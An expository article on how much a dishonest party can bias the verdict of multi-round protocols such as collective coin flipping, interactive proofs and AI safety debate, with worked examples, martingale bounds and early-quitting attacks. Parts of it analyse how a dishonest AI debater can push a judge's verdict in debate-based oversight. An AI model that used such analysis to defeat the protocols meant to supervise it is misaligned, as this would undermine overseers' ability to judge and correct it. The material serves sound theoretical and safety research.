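# How far a dishonest party can influence the outcome of a multi-round debate or interactive proof

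## What influence means and how to compute it in a small protocol

In a multi-round protocol, several parties send messages in turn, and then a fixed rule or a judge turns the full record (the transcript) into a verdict. Computer scientists use such protocols to agree on random numbers over a network and to check computations too long to repeat. Some also hope to use them to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In each case, a party may lie or choose its supposedly random messages to suit itself. For a small protocol, one can calculate exactly how far that party can push the verdict, and theorists have proved limits for many larger ones. Most of those limits concern messages made of random bits. It is harder to tell how much they imply about messages made of arguments, and the answer depends on definitions that vary between branches of the subject.

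### Three kinds of protocol

In collective coin flipping, several parties try to produce one random bit that none of them controls. Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai retell the story Blum used to introduce the two-party version in *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* (2011). Alice and Bob are divorcing and want to toss a coin to decide who keeps the car, but they refuse to be in the same room, so they have to do it by telephone. The resulting bit is the verdict, heads for Alice and tails for Bob, and either of them may cheat.

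*Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (Ben-Or and Linial, 1985) studies the version with many players, some of them dishonest. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) describes the model it introduced. Every message goes out on one public channel, the dishonest players have unlimited computing power, and in each round they can wait for the honest players' messages before choosing their own. *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumptions, with an adversary who picks which players to control before the protocol begins.

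In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and decides whether to accept. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of Marla, who claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. She turns her back while Arthur pours the drinks into two unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them. They repeat this 50 times, and Arthur accepts the claim if she is right every time and rejects it otherwise. Only Marla can be dishonest. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, explains that the verifier protects its own interests by following a predetermined procedure, and nobody relies on the prover to protect them.

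A debate sets two provers against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human picks the winner. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice answering Alaska and Bob answering Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has no more statements that it expects would change the judge's mind. The verdict is the name of the winner. Either debater may be dishonest, while the judge is honest but knows less than both.

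### Influence, completeness and soundness error

Fix one dishonest party D and one verdict, say 1. Let p be the probability of verdict 1 when every party, D included, follows the protocol. Let p(D) be the highest probability of verdict 1 that D can bring about by any choice of messages while the others stay honest. The influence of D towards 1 is

I₁(D) = p(D) − p.

Alon and Naor (2002), in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, give this definition for groups as well as single players. They define influence towards 0 in the same way and call the sum of the two the total influence. A prover or debater normally wants one particular verdict, so the one-sided influence is the relevant measure. Because influence subtracts the probability of that verdict under honest play, a party that gets its way 90% of the time has an influence of 0.4 if honest play would have given it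 50%, and 0 if honest play would also have given it 90%.

Published bounds do not all measure this quantity, so it helps to check the definition first. Dodis's survey calls a coin-flipping protocol resilient if each outcome keeps at least some fixed positive probability, which may be tiny, whatever the dishonest players do. A protocol in which they can turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 99% of the time still counts as resilient, although their influence is 0.49. Texts on Boolean functions use "influence" to mean the chance that a single player's bit decides the result.

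For proofs and debates, theorists usually state two guarantees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them for debate as follows. Prover A argues that a claim x is true, prover B disputes it, and the verifier V outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The protocol has completeness c and soundness error s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, if two conditions hold:

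- For every true x and every strategy B′ of the opponent, the honest A achieves Pr[V = 1] ≥ c.
- For every false x and every strategy A′ of the opponent, the honest B keeps Pr[V = 1] ≤ s.

The opponent may compute for as long as it likes, while the honest provers have to work within a stated time limit.

In an interactive proof, only the soundness condition has to hold against every opponent. Arora and Barak require that some prover convince the verifier of each true claim with probability at least 2/3, and that no prover get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. A truthful prover faces no opponent, but a truthful debater does, so a low c in a debate means that a liar can often defeat a true claim.

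The exact constants matter less than the gap between them. Goldreich sets the soundness error at 1/2 and notes that k repetitions reduce it to 2⁻ᵏ. If Marla cannot taste a difference and guesses, she passes all 50 rounds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

Completeness (c) and soundness error (s) give the worst final probabilities of acceptance for true and false claims. They only bound influence, which also depends on the probability of acceptance under honest play. If honest play by both sides accepts a true claim with probability p, a dishonest B can lower that by at most p − c. If honest play accepts a false claim with probability q, a dishonest A can raise that by at most s − q. The main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for judges whose answers vary at random has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. In that protocol, B's influence is at most 1/15 if honest play accepts a true claim with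 probability 2/3, and at most 2/5 if honest play accepts it with certainty.

Influence can also be described in terms of game theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set A's payoff to Pr[V = 1] and B's to 1 − Pr[V = 1], so on a true claim A has a strategy worth at least c whatever B does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and uses the game's value, which is the payoff when both sides play optimally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires that every equilibrium of the game lead A to answer almost all questions correctly. Such an equilibrium guarantee applies to debaters that training has already brought to the point where neither gains by changing strategy, while a bound on influence applies to any opponent, provided that the other side follows its prescribed strategy.

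### Working backwards through the tree

To compute an influence exactly, draw the protocol as a tree. The root is the start, each branch is a possible message, and each leaf is a complete transcript marked with its verdict. Then fill in the probability of verdict 1 at every node, beginning at the leaves:

1. A leaf gets 1 or 0, according to its verdict.
2. A node where a random move comes next gets the average of its children, weighted by the probabilities that the protocol prescribes.
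3. A node where an honest party moves by a fixed strategy gets the value of the child to which that strategy leads.
4. A node where the dishonest party moves gets the largest value among its children if that party wants verdict 1, and the smallest if it wants 0.

The number at the root is p(D). A second pass with D honest gives p, and the difference between the two is D's influence. Alon and Naor use the rule of maxima and averages for leader election, in which the players choose one of themselves, but the rule also works for coin flips.

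A small tree from Maji and colleagues shows why the calculation has to start at the leaves. With their free parameter set to 0.1, Alice moves first. If she goes right, Bob ends the game, and an honest Bob declares 1 with probability 0.6. If she goes left, she moves again and picks one of two endings, in which an honest Bob declares 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9. When both players are honest, Alice randomizes her moves so that the probability of outcome 1 is 0.4 after she goes left and 0.5 for the whole game.

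Suppose Alice is dishonest and wants a 1. Working backwards, she finds that the left branch is worth max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9 to her, because she also controls the next move. Her influence is therefore 0.4. That is four times what she would get by greedily choosing the right branch, which has the higher value under honest play (0.6). A dishonest Bob who wants a 0 has even more influence, because he declares the result at every ending and can always declare a 0.

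The rule assumes that the dishonest party sees every earlier message. If it doesn't, it has to pick one move for all the situations it cannot tell apart, so the calculation averages over those situations first and then takes the maximum. Suppose Marla cannot taste the difference in one round of the tasting test. She must say "Coke is on the left" or "Coke is on the right" without seeing how Arthur placed the cups. Either answer is right with probability 1/2, so the maximum of the averages is 1/2. If she could see the cups being filled, she could answer correctly in each case, and the average of the maxima would be 1.

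### Majority votes and the last speaker

Suppose three players each send a random bit and the majority decides. Players 1 and 2 are honest. Player 3 speaks last and wants verdict 1.

| First two bits | Probability | Chance of verdict 1, honest player 3 | Chance of verdict 1, dishonest player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1/2 | 3/4 |

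The influence is 1/4, and all of it comes from the middle row. Speaking last gives player 3 no advantage here. In a majority vote, sending a 1 never hurts a player who wants the outcome to be 1, so a dishonest player who speaks first sends a 1 and loses only if both later bits are 0, which again gives a 3/4 chance of winning.

With more voters, a single vote rarely decides the outcome. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the exact chance that it does for an odd number n of voters. The other n − 1 votes must split evenly, which happens with probability C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about √(2/(πn)), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For n = 101, this is about 0.08.

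The shift in the verdict is half as large, about 0.04, because an honest random bit would have produced the wanted result in half of the decisive cases anyway. Dodis gives this factor of one half for any one-round protocol with one bit per player. One dishonest voter among 101 can therefore raise the probability of the result they want from 0.50 to about 0.54. This shift shrinks slowly as n grows, and it takes about 1,600 voters to reduce it to 0.01. Ben-Or and Linial found voting schemes that are significantly more robust than majority against unfair players.

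Other rules give a dishonest party much more influence. Suppose A sends a bit, then B sends a bit, and the verdict is their exclusive OR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A dishonest A facing an honest B has no influence, because B's random bit makes both verdicts equally likely whatever A sent. A dishonest B can read A's bit and then choose the bit that gives the verdict B wants, which raises that verdict's probability from 1/2 to 1. Adding honest players does not help because, as Dodis points out, the last of n players to speak controls the exclusive OR completely. With a hundred honest participants, a liar who speaks last still has an influence of 1/2, compared with 0.04 under the previous rule.

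### With two parties, one can always force a verdict

Neither a better rule nor more rounds can repair the two-party coin against opponents with unlimited computing power. In any finite protocol between A and B where all messages are public, the parties speak one at a time, and the transcript alone determines the verdict, either A can force verdict 1 whatever B does, or B can force verdict 0 whatever A does.

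The proof labels every node of the tree, from the leaves up. A node gets the label A if A can force verdict 1 from there, and the label B if B can force verdict 0.

- A leaf with verdict 1 gets the label A, and a leaf with verdict 0 gets the label B.
- At a node where A speaks, look at the children. If one of them has the label A, then A moves to it, and the node gets the label A. If all of them have the label B, then B can force 0 after any message from A, and the node gets the label B.
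- At a node where B speaks, the same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged. One child labelled B is enough for B, and otherwise the node gets the label A.

Since the tree is finite, the labelling reaches the root, and the label there names the party that can force its verdict. ∎

Exchanging 0 and 1 in the argument shows that either A can force 0 or B can force 1 also holds. Together, the two statements imply that either one party controls the coin completely, as the last speaker does with the exclusive OR, or both parties can force the same verdict, as when the verdict is 1 if anyone sends a 1. If honest play gives a fair coin, a party that can force a verdict has an influence of 1/2 towards it, the largest possible. Dodis credits Saks with the general version, which covers any split of n players into two camps and so limits the coalitions that a protocol can withstand.

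The result depends heavily on two of its conditions. The first is that only the two parties take part. A trusted judge who tosses coins would add nodes where neither party chooses the branch, and the labelling fails there. The second is that the cheat has unlimited computing power. Maji and colleagues note that a cheat who could solve every problem in PSPACE could carry out the attack on any efficient protocol. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and no known efficient method solves all of them. If one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute and hard to invert), Alice and Bob can toss their coin by telephone after all, and a cheat with ordinary computing power gains only a negligible advantage.

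Maji and colleagues devised an attack that falls between the two extremes. The cheat favours the more promising branch more strongly when its advantage is clearer, and otherwise stays close to honest play. In any efficient two-party protocol for a fair coin, one of the parties could use this attack to move the probability of verdict 1 to about 3/4 or about 1/4, provided it could solve problems in NP (those whose solutions are quick to check).

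### Why nobody computes the tree of a real debate

In principle, the backward calculation would also give the exact influence of a dishonest debater, but the tree is far too large. If each statement is only 100 bits long, roughly a dozen letters, and the debate ends after six statements, the tree has 2⁶⁰⁰ leaves, about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Irving and colleagues built their proposal around this fact. They argue that the reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, while a debate follows a single path through it, and that this path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if strong debaters chose it.

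A cleverer search would not avoid the problem in general. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an efficient algorithm H and write the claim that the first debater can win as ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. This means the first debater has an opening statement such that, for every reply, they have a further statement, and so on, after which H rules for the first debater on question q. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. An efficient general method for working out who wins these debates would therefore solve all of those problems efficiently. The same difficulty arises with one prover. Arora and Barak observe that a computer can find the prover's best strategy against a given verifier in polynomial space, but the corresponding time bound is exponential.

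Real debates also lack some of the inputs. The calculation requires, for each leaf, the probability that the judge picks Alice after reading that transcript, and with a human judge the only direct way to learn it is to ask, one transcript at a time. It also requires a prescribed strategy at the honest debater's nodes, such as "send a fair random bit". Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whoever said "the most useful true thing", which is sensible advice for a debater but does not determine which branch to take. Until someone specifies the honest strategy more closely, neither the baseline p nor the influence has a definite value. Even with a definite strategy, a proof about a long protocol has to bound the value at the root without visiting the leaves, for instance by tracking how the expected outcome changes with each message.

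## Bounding influence round by round in a long protocol

The whole tree of a long protocol is too large to fill in, but we can follow one number along a path through it. This number is the probability of verdict 1, given the messages so far, if everyone plays honestly from then on. Let X₀ = p be its value before the first message, and Xᵢ its value after message i. For a protocol with r messages, X₀, X₁, …, Xᵣ is the expected-outcome sequence. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, call the change from Xᵢ₋₁ to Xᵢ the "jump" of message i.

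When everyone is honest, the sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Individual messages may raise or lower X, but the averaging rule in the backward calculation makes the average change zero. If the complete transcript determines the verdict, Xᵣ is either 0 or 1.

In the majority vote with three voters, for instance, X starts at 1/2, and the first vote moves it to 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the first vote is 1. If the second is also 1, X moves to 1 and the outcome is decided. If the second is 0, X returns to 1/2, and the third vote moves it to 0 or 1.

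### How large the jumps have to be

A sequence that starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1 has to move, and the martingale property fixes by how much in total. Write Jᵢ for the jump of message i. The jumps add up to Xᵣ − X₀, so squaring and averaging gives

E[(Xᵣ − X₀)²] = E[J₁²] + … + E[Jᵣ²] + (terms of the form 2E[JᵢJₖ], with i < k).

The terms in brackets are all zero. After message i, the jump Jᵢ is a fixed number, while the later jump Jₖ still averages to zero. The left-hand side is the variance of a bit that equals 1 with probability p, which is p(1 − p). Therefore

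E[J₁²] + … + E[Jᵣ²] = p(1 − p).

For the three voters, the expected squared jumps are 1/16, 1/16 and 1/8, and they add up to 1/4, as they should.

Since this total is the sum of r terms, at least one term is p(1 − p)/r or more, so some round has a root-mean-square jump of at least √(p(1 − p)/r). With r = 100, this bound is 0.05 for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for p = 0.99. Adding rounds lowers the bound slowly. For p = 0.5, reducing it from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100.

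A dishonest party can bias the verdict if it controls a message that can change X by a large amount. It sends the message that gives the value of X it likes best, then plays honestly. Because the sequence is a martingale from that point on, the final probability of verdict 1 equals that value. If an honest party would choose at random between a message that raises X by 0.05 and one that lowers it by 0.05, a dishonest party gains 0.05 by choosing the one it prefers.

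With more messages to choose from, the gain depends on the direction. Let u be the largest rise available and d the largest fall. Every possible jump J lies between −d and u, so (u − J)(J + d) is never negative. Because J averages to zero, averaging this product gives E[J²] ≤ ud. So u and d cannot both be smaller than the root-mean-square jump, and the party can move X at least that far in one direction, though it may be the wrong one. Suppose that X is 0.99 and an honest message would take it to 1 with probability 0.99 and to 0 with probability 0.01. The root-mean-square jump is about 0.1, but a party that controls this message gains 0.99 if it wants verdict 0 and only 0.01 if it wants verdict 1.

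Root-mean-square figures also give a lot of weight to rare, large jumps. The last of 101 voters moves X by 1/2 if the other votes split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, and otherwise does not move it. The root-mean-square jump of that vote is 0.14, but a dishonest last voter gains only 0.04 on average. Haitner and Karidi-Heller point out that in a majority vote among n voters, the jumps are of order 1/√n except at the very end.

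A dishonest party can also deviate more than once, and small gains accumulate. Haitner and Omri, in *Coin Flipping with Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions*, study a party that deviates at every turn. It samples a random honest continuation that ends in verdict 1, sends the first message of that continuation, and samples again at its next turn. If both parties in a fair two-party coin flip did this, the verdict would always be 1, and each transcript that leads to it would occur with twice its honest probability. This factor of two is the product of one factor from each party's messages. When only one party cheats, only its own factor applies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two parties' probabilities of getting verdict 1 when each cheats alone is at least 1/2, so at least one of them gets verdict 1 with probability at least √(1/2), or about 0.71.

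This attack gives an influence of about 0.21, however many rounds the protocol has. A party that deviates only once is guaranteed a gain of order 1/√r in a protocol with r rounds. The first attack is weaker than one that forces the verdict, but it needs less computing power. Haitner and Omri prove that an efficient version achieves almost the same gain if one-way functions do not exist.

### An upper bound for any kind of message

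Suppose that dishonest party D wants verdict 1 and that, at each of D's turns t, no message from D can raise X by more than δₜ, whatever the transcript so far. Then D's influence is at most the sum of the δₜ over all of D's turns.

The proof is short. The final value of X minus its starting value is the sum of all the jumps. The honest parties' jumps still average to zero, because those parties still choose their messages with the prescribed probabilities. Each of D's own jumps is at most δₜ. ∎

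The proof uses only each message's effect on X, so it applies whether the message is a random bit, a step in a calculation or an argument. If D sends 50 messages and none can raise X by more than 0.002, D's influence is at most 50 × 0.002 = 0.10. D could then raise the probability of a verdict from 0.50 under honest play to at most 0.60.

Some protocols reach this limit exactly. In one example, D sends 50 bits, which an honest D chooses at random. A trusted lottery then declares verdict 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.004k, where k is the number of 1s D sent. An honest D sends 25 ones on average, so the overall probability of verdict 1 is 0.5. Each 1 raises X by 0.002 and each 0 lowers it by 0.002, so a dishonest D can raise the probability to 0.6 by sending fifty 1s.

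In other protocols, the sum of the caps overstates a dishonest party's influence. In the small tree from Maji and colleagues, Alice's best first move raises X from 0.5 to 0.6, and her best second move raises it from 0.4 to 0.9. The caps of 0.1 and 0.5 add up to 0.6, but her true influence is 0.4 because she cannot make both moves in one game.

The lottery also shows how easily the largest jump in a protocol can be mistaken for D's influence. The lottery's jump is about 0.5 and accounts for 0.2498 of the total squared movement of 0.25, but D does not control it and gains nothing from it. D's influence is 0.10. The variance calculation guarantees a large jump in some round, but it does not determine who speaks in that round.

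The additive bound is most useful when someone other than D accounts for most of the movement. Suppose that p = 0.5, that 100 messages share the movement equally, and that each message can raise X by as much as it can lower it. Each cap is then at least 0.05. If D sends 50 of the messages, its caps add up to at least 2.5, which gives no limit because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The caps can be much smaller if D's messages can raise X only slightly but lower it a lot. The bound then limits D's influence towards verdict 1, but D may still have a large influence towards verdict 0. In a two-party coin flip with no trusted lottery, the caps cannot be small for both parties, because at least one of them can force a verdict. For a fair coin, that party's caps towards that verdict must add up to at least 1/2.

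Averages over honest transcripts can also hide a decisive message. Suppose an honest D requests an appeal in one run out of 1,000, and after an appeal D's next message decides the verdict. An honest D chooses that message at random, so it moves X by 1/2 in those runs, and its average jump over all runs is only 0.0005. A dishonest D requests an appeal every time and has an influence of 1/2. The caps δₜ therefore have to hold at every position D can reach, including those an honest D almost never reaches.

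### Quitting early

D can also stop replying. If the others still have to produce a verdict, silence is one more message D can send, and the caps have to cover it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in some protocols a dishonest party can bias the outcome by at least a certain amount just by stopping early.

His theorem concerns two parties, A and B, who exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit. If one quits, the other must still output a bit. If the two outputs agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε when both parties are honest, then one of the parties can bias the other's output by at least ε/(4r + 1). When honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), or about 0.00125 for 100 rounds.

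The proof uses the output each party would give if the other quit. Let aᵢ be A's output if B quits at round i, and let bᵢ be B's output if A completes round i and then quits. Before any messages are sent, these default outputs are independent, so if they are fair bits, they match with probability 1/2. By the end, they match with probability at least 1/2 + ε. At some round in between, one party must have information about the outcome that the other's default output does not yet reflect, and it can use that information to bias the outcome.

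If A wants B to output 0, for example, it plays honestly until round i and computes aᵢ. If aᵢ is 0, A sends its message for that round and quits in the next, which leaves B with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A quits immediately, which leaves B with bᵢ₋₁. Cleve considers four such strategies for each round, one for each combination of cheating party and target bit, plus one in which A quits at the start. When he adds the biases of all 4r + 1 strategies, most terms cancel and the sum is at least ε, so at least one strategy must achieve a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1).

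To carry out any of these strategies, a party only needs to be able to run the honest protocol and stop, so no cryptographic assumption can rule them out. This is consistent with the result that Alice and Bob can toss a coin by telephone with a negligible advantage for a cheat, provided that one-way functions exist. If they are tossing for a car and Alice hangs up, Bob can keep the car, so she gains nothing by stopping early.

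Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) distinguish strong from weak fairness in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*. Strong fairness means that a dishonest party cannot noticeably bias the outcome in either direction, while weak fairness, which Blum originally asked for, means only that it cannot bias the outcome in its own favour. Cleve's theorem rules out strong fairness for two parties, but the bias it guarantees may work against the party that quits. If everyone knows which verdict each party wants, as in a debate between two sides, a rule that quitters forfeit removes the benefit of quitting.

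Forfeiture works less well in larger groups. Chung and colleagues prove that if at least two participants want each verdict, no protocol can fully protect an honest participant when all the others collude. This holds even if the colluders have ordinary computing power and break the protocol only by quitting early.

### Why bounds of 1/r and 1/√r can both hold

Cleve also described a protocol whose bias was well above his lower limit. B first sends A a list of r encrypted random bits. In each round, A announces a random bit and B reveals the key to one of the encrypted bits. The exclusive OR of the two bits is the result of that round, and the majority of the r results decides the coin flip. If B stops, A fills in the missing bits at random. B sees each result before A does, so it can suppress one it dislikes by quitting. This changes the balance by at most one vote, which matters with a probability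 of order 1/√r. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the lower limit was 0.0001 and the protocol allowed a bias of 0.01.

In 1993 Cleve and Impagliazzo gave a reason to think the larger figure was correct. They proved that any martingale that starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1 after r steps has, with at least some constant probability, a jump of order 1/√r or more. The variance calculation alone does not imply this, because a few unusual runs with very large jumps could account for all of the variance. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2018) explains the theorem and the attack based on it.

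The attack is again to quit at the right moment. Before sending each message, a dishonest party that wants a 0 works out what the message would do to X. If X would rise by about 1/√r, the party quits instead, and the other party gives its default output, which still reflects the lower value. This assumes that the default outputs follow X closely. If they do not, the dishonest party can quit when they differ from X in its favour. For at least one party and one target bit, the attack produces a bias of order 1/√r.

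X can be hard to work out. Beimel and colleagues note that doing so may require inverting a one-way function, even after the first message. Cleve and Impagliazzo's theorem therefore applies to a party with unlimited computing power, although that party follows the protocol until it quits. Cleve's earlier theorem also covers parties with limited computing power, but gives a smaller bias.

Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, found a two-party protocol that comes close to Cleve's limit. A simplified version with a trusted dealer works as follows:

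1. The dealer secretly picks a round i* at random from the r rounds, and a random bit c.
2. For every round before i*, it prepares two independent random bits, one for each party. From round i* onwards, both parties' bits equal c.
3. The dealer splits each bit into two shares that reveal nothing separately, and gives one to each party. In each round the parties exchange shares, so that each learns its own bit for that round.
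4. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it learned. If nobody quits, both output c.

Quitting can help only in round i*. Before that round, it leaves the other party with a random bit that the quitter knows nothing about, and afterward the other party already has c. The quitter does not know which round is i*, so it picks the right one with probability at most 1/r. Even in that round, the other party's previous bit equals c half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). The full protocol also randomizes which party learns its bit first, which roughly halves the bias, to 1/(4r − c′) for some constant c′. For 100 rounds that is about 0.0025, or twice Cleve's lower limit.

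To replace the dealer, Moran and colleagues use a cryptographic procedure based on oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver obtains one without learning the other or revealing which one it chose. Anyone who knew i* would see the expected outcome jump from 1/2 to 0 or 1 in that round. The protocol hides this jump from parties with limited computing power but does not make it smaller. It does not contradict Cleve and Impagliazzo, because the limit of order 1/√r still applies to a party with unlimited power.

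Moran and colleagues point out that the larger limit also applies to any protocol that uses cryptographic commitment schemes, which lock in a choice without revealing it, as long as the protocol doesn't depend on how those schemes work internally. Cleve's majority protocol and its relatives are examples.

In larger groups, even a coalition with limited computing power can achieve a bias close to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. Beimel and colleagues show that if there are n parties and nᵏ ≥ r for some constant k, a coalition of all but one party can bias the remaining party's output by about 1/(√r · (log r)ᵏ) by quitting at the right moment. The coalition uses the bits its own members would output if the others quit, which are easy to compute, to estimate both the expected outcome and the honest party's default output, so it does not need to work out X from the transcript. With enough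 members, these estimates are accurate enough for the coalition to tell when to quit.

For groups of this size, the attack achieves nearly as much bias as the best protocol allows, which is of order n/√r. If n = r^(1/100), the protocol allows a bias of order r^(−0.49), and the attack achieves r^(−0.50), apart from logarithmic factors.

Protocols with fewer parties can have less bias. Beimel, Omri and Orlov write in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that for more than two decades the best known protocols had a bias of t/√r, where t is the number of dishonest parties and r is the number of rounds. Haitner and Karidi-Heller credit the three with a protocol whose bias falls in proportion to 1/r when the number of parties is fixed and fewer than two thirds of them are dishonest.

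## How many dishonest participants a protocol of random messages can tolerate

Two parties with unlimited computing power cannot toss a fair coin, because one of them can always force an outcome. A larger group can do it without cryptography if enough of its members are honest. How many dishonest members it can tolerate depends on the number of rounds, the length of the messages, and whether the adversary has to choose in advance which members to corrupt.

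The usual setting is the full-information model of Ben-Or and Linial, which has n players and k rounds. In each round, honest players send fresh random bits and dishonest players speak last. One adversary coordinates all the dishonest players but cannot see the random bits of later rounds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat speaking last as the worst case for a network where messages within a round may arrive in any order.

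This rule makes the problem hard. If all players had to send their bits at the same time, a single honest player would make the exclusive OR of the bits perfectly fair.

### One round of single bits

When dishonest players speak last, majority voting does far better than the exclusive OR. Suppose b of a million players are dishonest and all vote 1. The number of honest votes for 1 has a standard deviation of about 500, and the dishonest players raise the expected total for 1 by b/2. So 500 dishonest players raise the probability of verdict 1 from 0.50 to 0.69, 1,000 raise it to 0.84, and about 2,300 raise it to 0.99. In general, majority voting among n players tolerates on the order of √n dishonest players.

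Ben-Or and Linial improved on this with a protocol that tolerates order n^0.63 dishonest players, or about 6,000 in a million. The protocol takes the majority vote in each group of three players, then the majority in each group of three results, and so on until one result remains. To guarantee the outcome, a coalition must control two of the three votes at every level. With h levels there are 3ʰ players, and the coalition needs 2ʰ of them, which is n^0.63.

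Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that there is a limit to how far one-round rules can improve on this. A player is decisive if changing its bit alone would change the verdict, and their theorem calls the probability of this the player's "influence". If honest play gives verdict 1 with probability p, some player is decisive with probability at least of order p(1 − p) · log n / n. Logarithms here are to base 2 unless stated otherwise.

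A simple averaging argument gives the same bound without the log n. For each group S of players, let χ_S be +1 if an even number of its members send a 1, and −1 otherwise. Any rule f with values 0 and 1 is a weighted sum of these parities, f = Σ a_S χ_S, known as its Fourier expansion. Write dᵢ for the probability that player i is decisive. Then

Σ a_S² over non-empty S = p(1 − p), and Σ dᵢ = 4 Σ |S| a_S².

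Every non-empty group has at least one member, so the dᵢ add up to at least 4p(1 − p), and some player's dᵢ is at least 4p(1 − p)/n.

To gain the extra factor, we must show that most of the squared weight lies on groups with at least order log n members. If some player is decisive with probability at least 1/√n, the theorem already holds, since 1/√n is far above log n / n. We can therefore assume that every player is decisive with probability below 1/√n. For each player, consider the function that is non-zero only where that player is decisive, which is zero on nearly all inputs. The hypercontractive inequality implies that such a function has very little weight on small groups, because a combination of small parities cannot be concentrated on a few inputs. When we sum over all players, either the dᵢ already have a large enough sum, or groups smaller than a certain constant times log n carry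 only a negligible share of p(1 − p). In the second case, |S| is at least of order log n for nearly all the weight, so the sum of the dᵢ is at least of order p(1 − p) log n. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

### From one player to a coalition

Applying the theorem repeatedly produces a coalition that controls the verdict. Assume first that the rule is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the verdict from 1 to 0. Fixing the bit of the most often decisive player at 1 raises the probability of verdict 1 by half the probability that this player is decisive. The theorem then applies to the remaining players, so the step can be repeated. Once verdict 1 has a probability of at least 1/2, each step reduces the probability of verdict 0 by at least a fraction of order log n / n. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01 therefore takes order n / log n players. The same procedure with 0s gives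 a coalition for verdict 0.

Rules that are not monotone resist coalitions no better than the best monotone rules. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) gives the standard argument that any rule can be rearranged, one player at a time, into a monotone rule with the same outcome probabilities when everyone is honest. No coalition has more power over the new rule than over the old one.

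A rule can make every player almost irrelevant and still be easy for a small group to control. The standard example is the tribes function, which also comes from Ben-Or and Linial. Divide a million players into 62,500 tribes of 16, and let the verdict be 1 if at least one tribe votes unanimously for 1. If all players are honest, this happens with probability about 0.61. A player is decisive only if its 15 fellow members all vote 1 and no other tribe is unanimous for 1, which happens with probability about 1 in 85,000. In a majority vote among a million players, the probability of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250. Each player's influence in tribes matches the minimum in the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem up to a constant factor, so the theorem can't be improved by more than that. But if the 16 members of one tribe are dishonest, they can force a verdict of 1 every time.

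Ajtai and Linial fixed this in 1993 by combining many tribes functions, each with a different division of the same players. The verdict is 1 only if all of them give 1. A coalition that fills a tribe in one division is scattered across many tribes in the others, so it gains little. For any δ > 0, there is a constant c such that no coalition of up to cn/(log n)² players can change the probability of either verdict by more than δ. Ajtai and Linial showed only that a suitable set of divisions exists, and later authors found explicit sets.

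For a million players, n/(log n)² is about 2,500 and n/log n is about 50,000. Nobody knows where the true limit for one round of single bits lies between these two orders of magnitude.

### Longer messages

Players who can send long messages might be harder to bias. Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the one-player theorem to messages of any length in 1992, and claimed that applying it repeatedly gave the result for coalitions. In Friedgut (2026), *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem*, the author recalls discovering as a first-year graduate student that an example in the 1992 paper refuted this claim.

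In a version of that example, each of n players sends a number from 0 to n − 1, and the verdict is 1 if nobody sends 0. If everyone plays honestly, the verdict is 1 with probability about 0.37. A single dishonest player can force verdict 0 by sending 0. Getting verdict 1 is much harder, because every honest player must also avoid 0. Even if half of the players are dishonest, they can raise its probability only to about 0.61.

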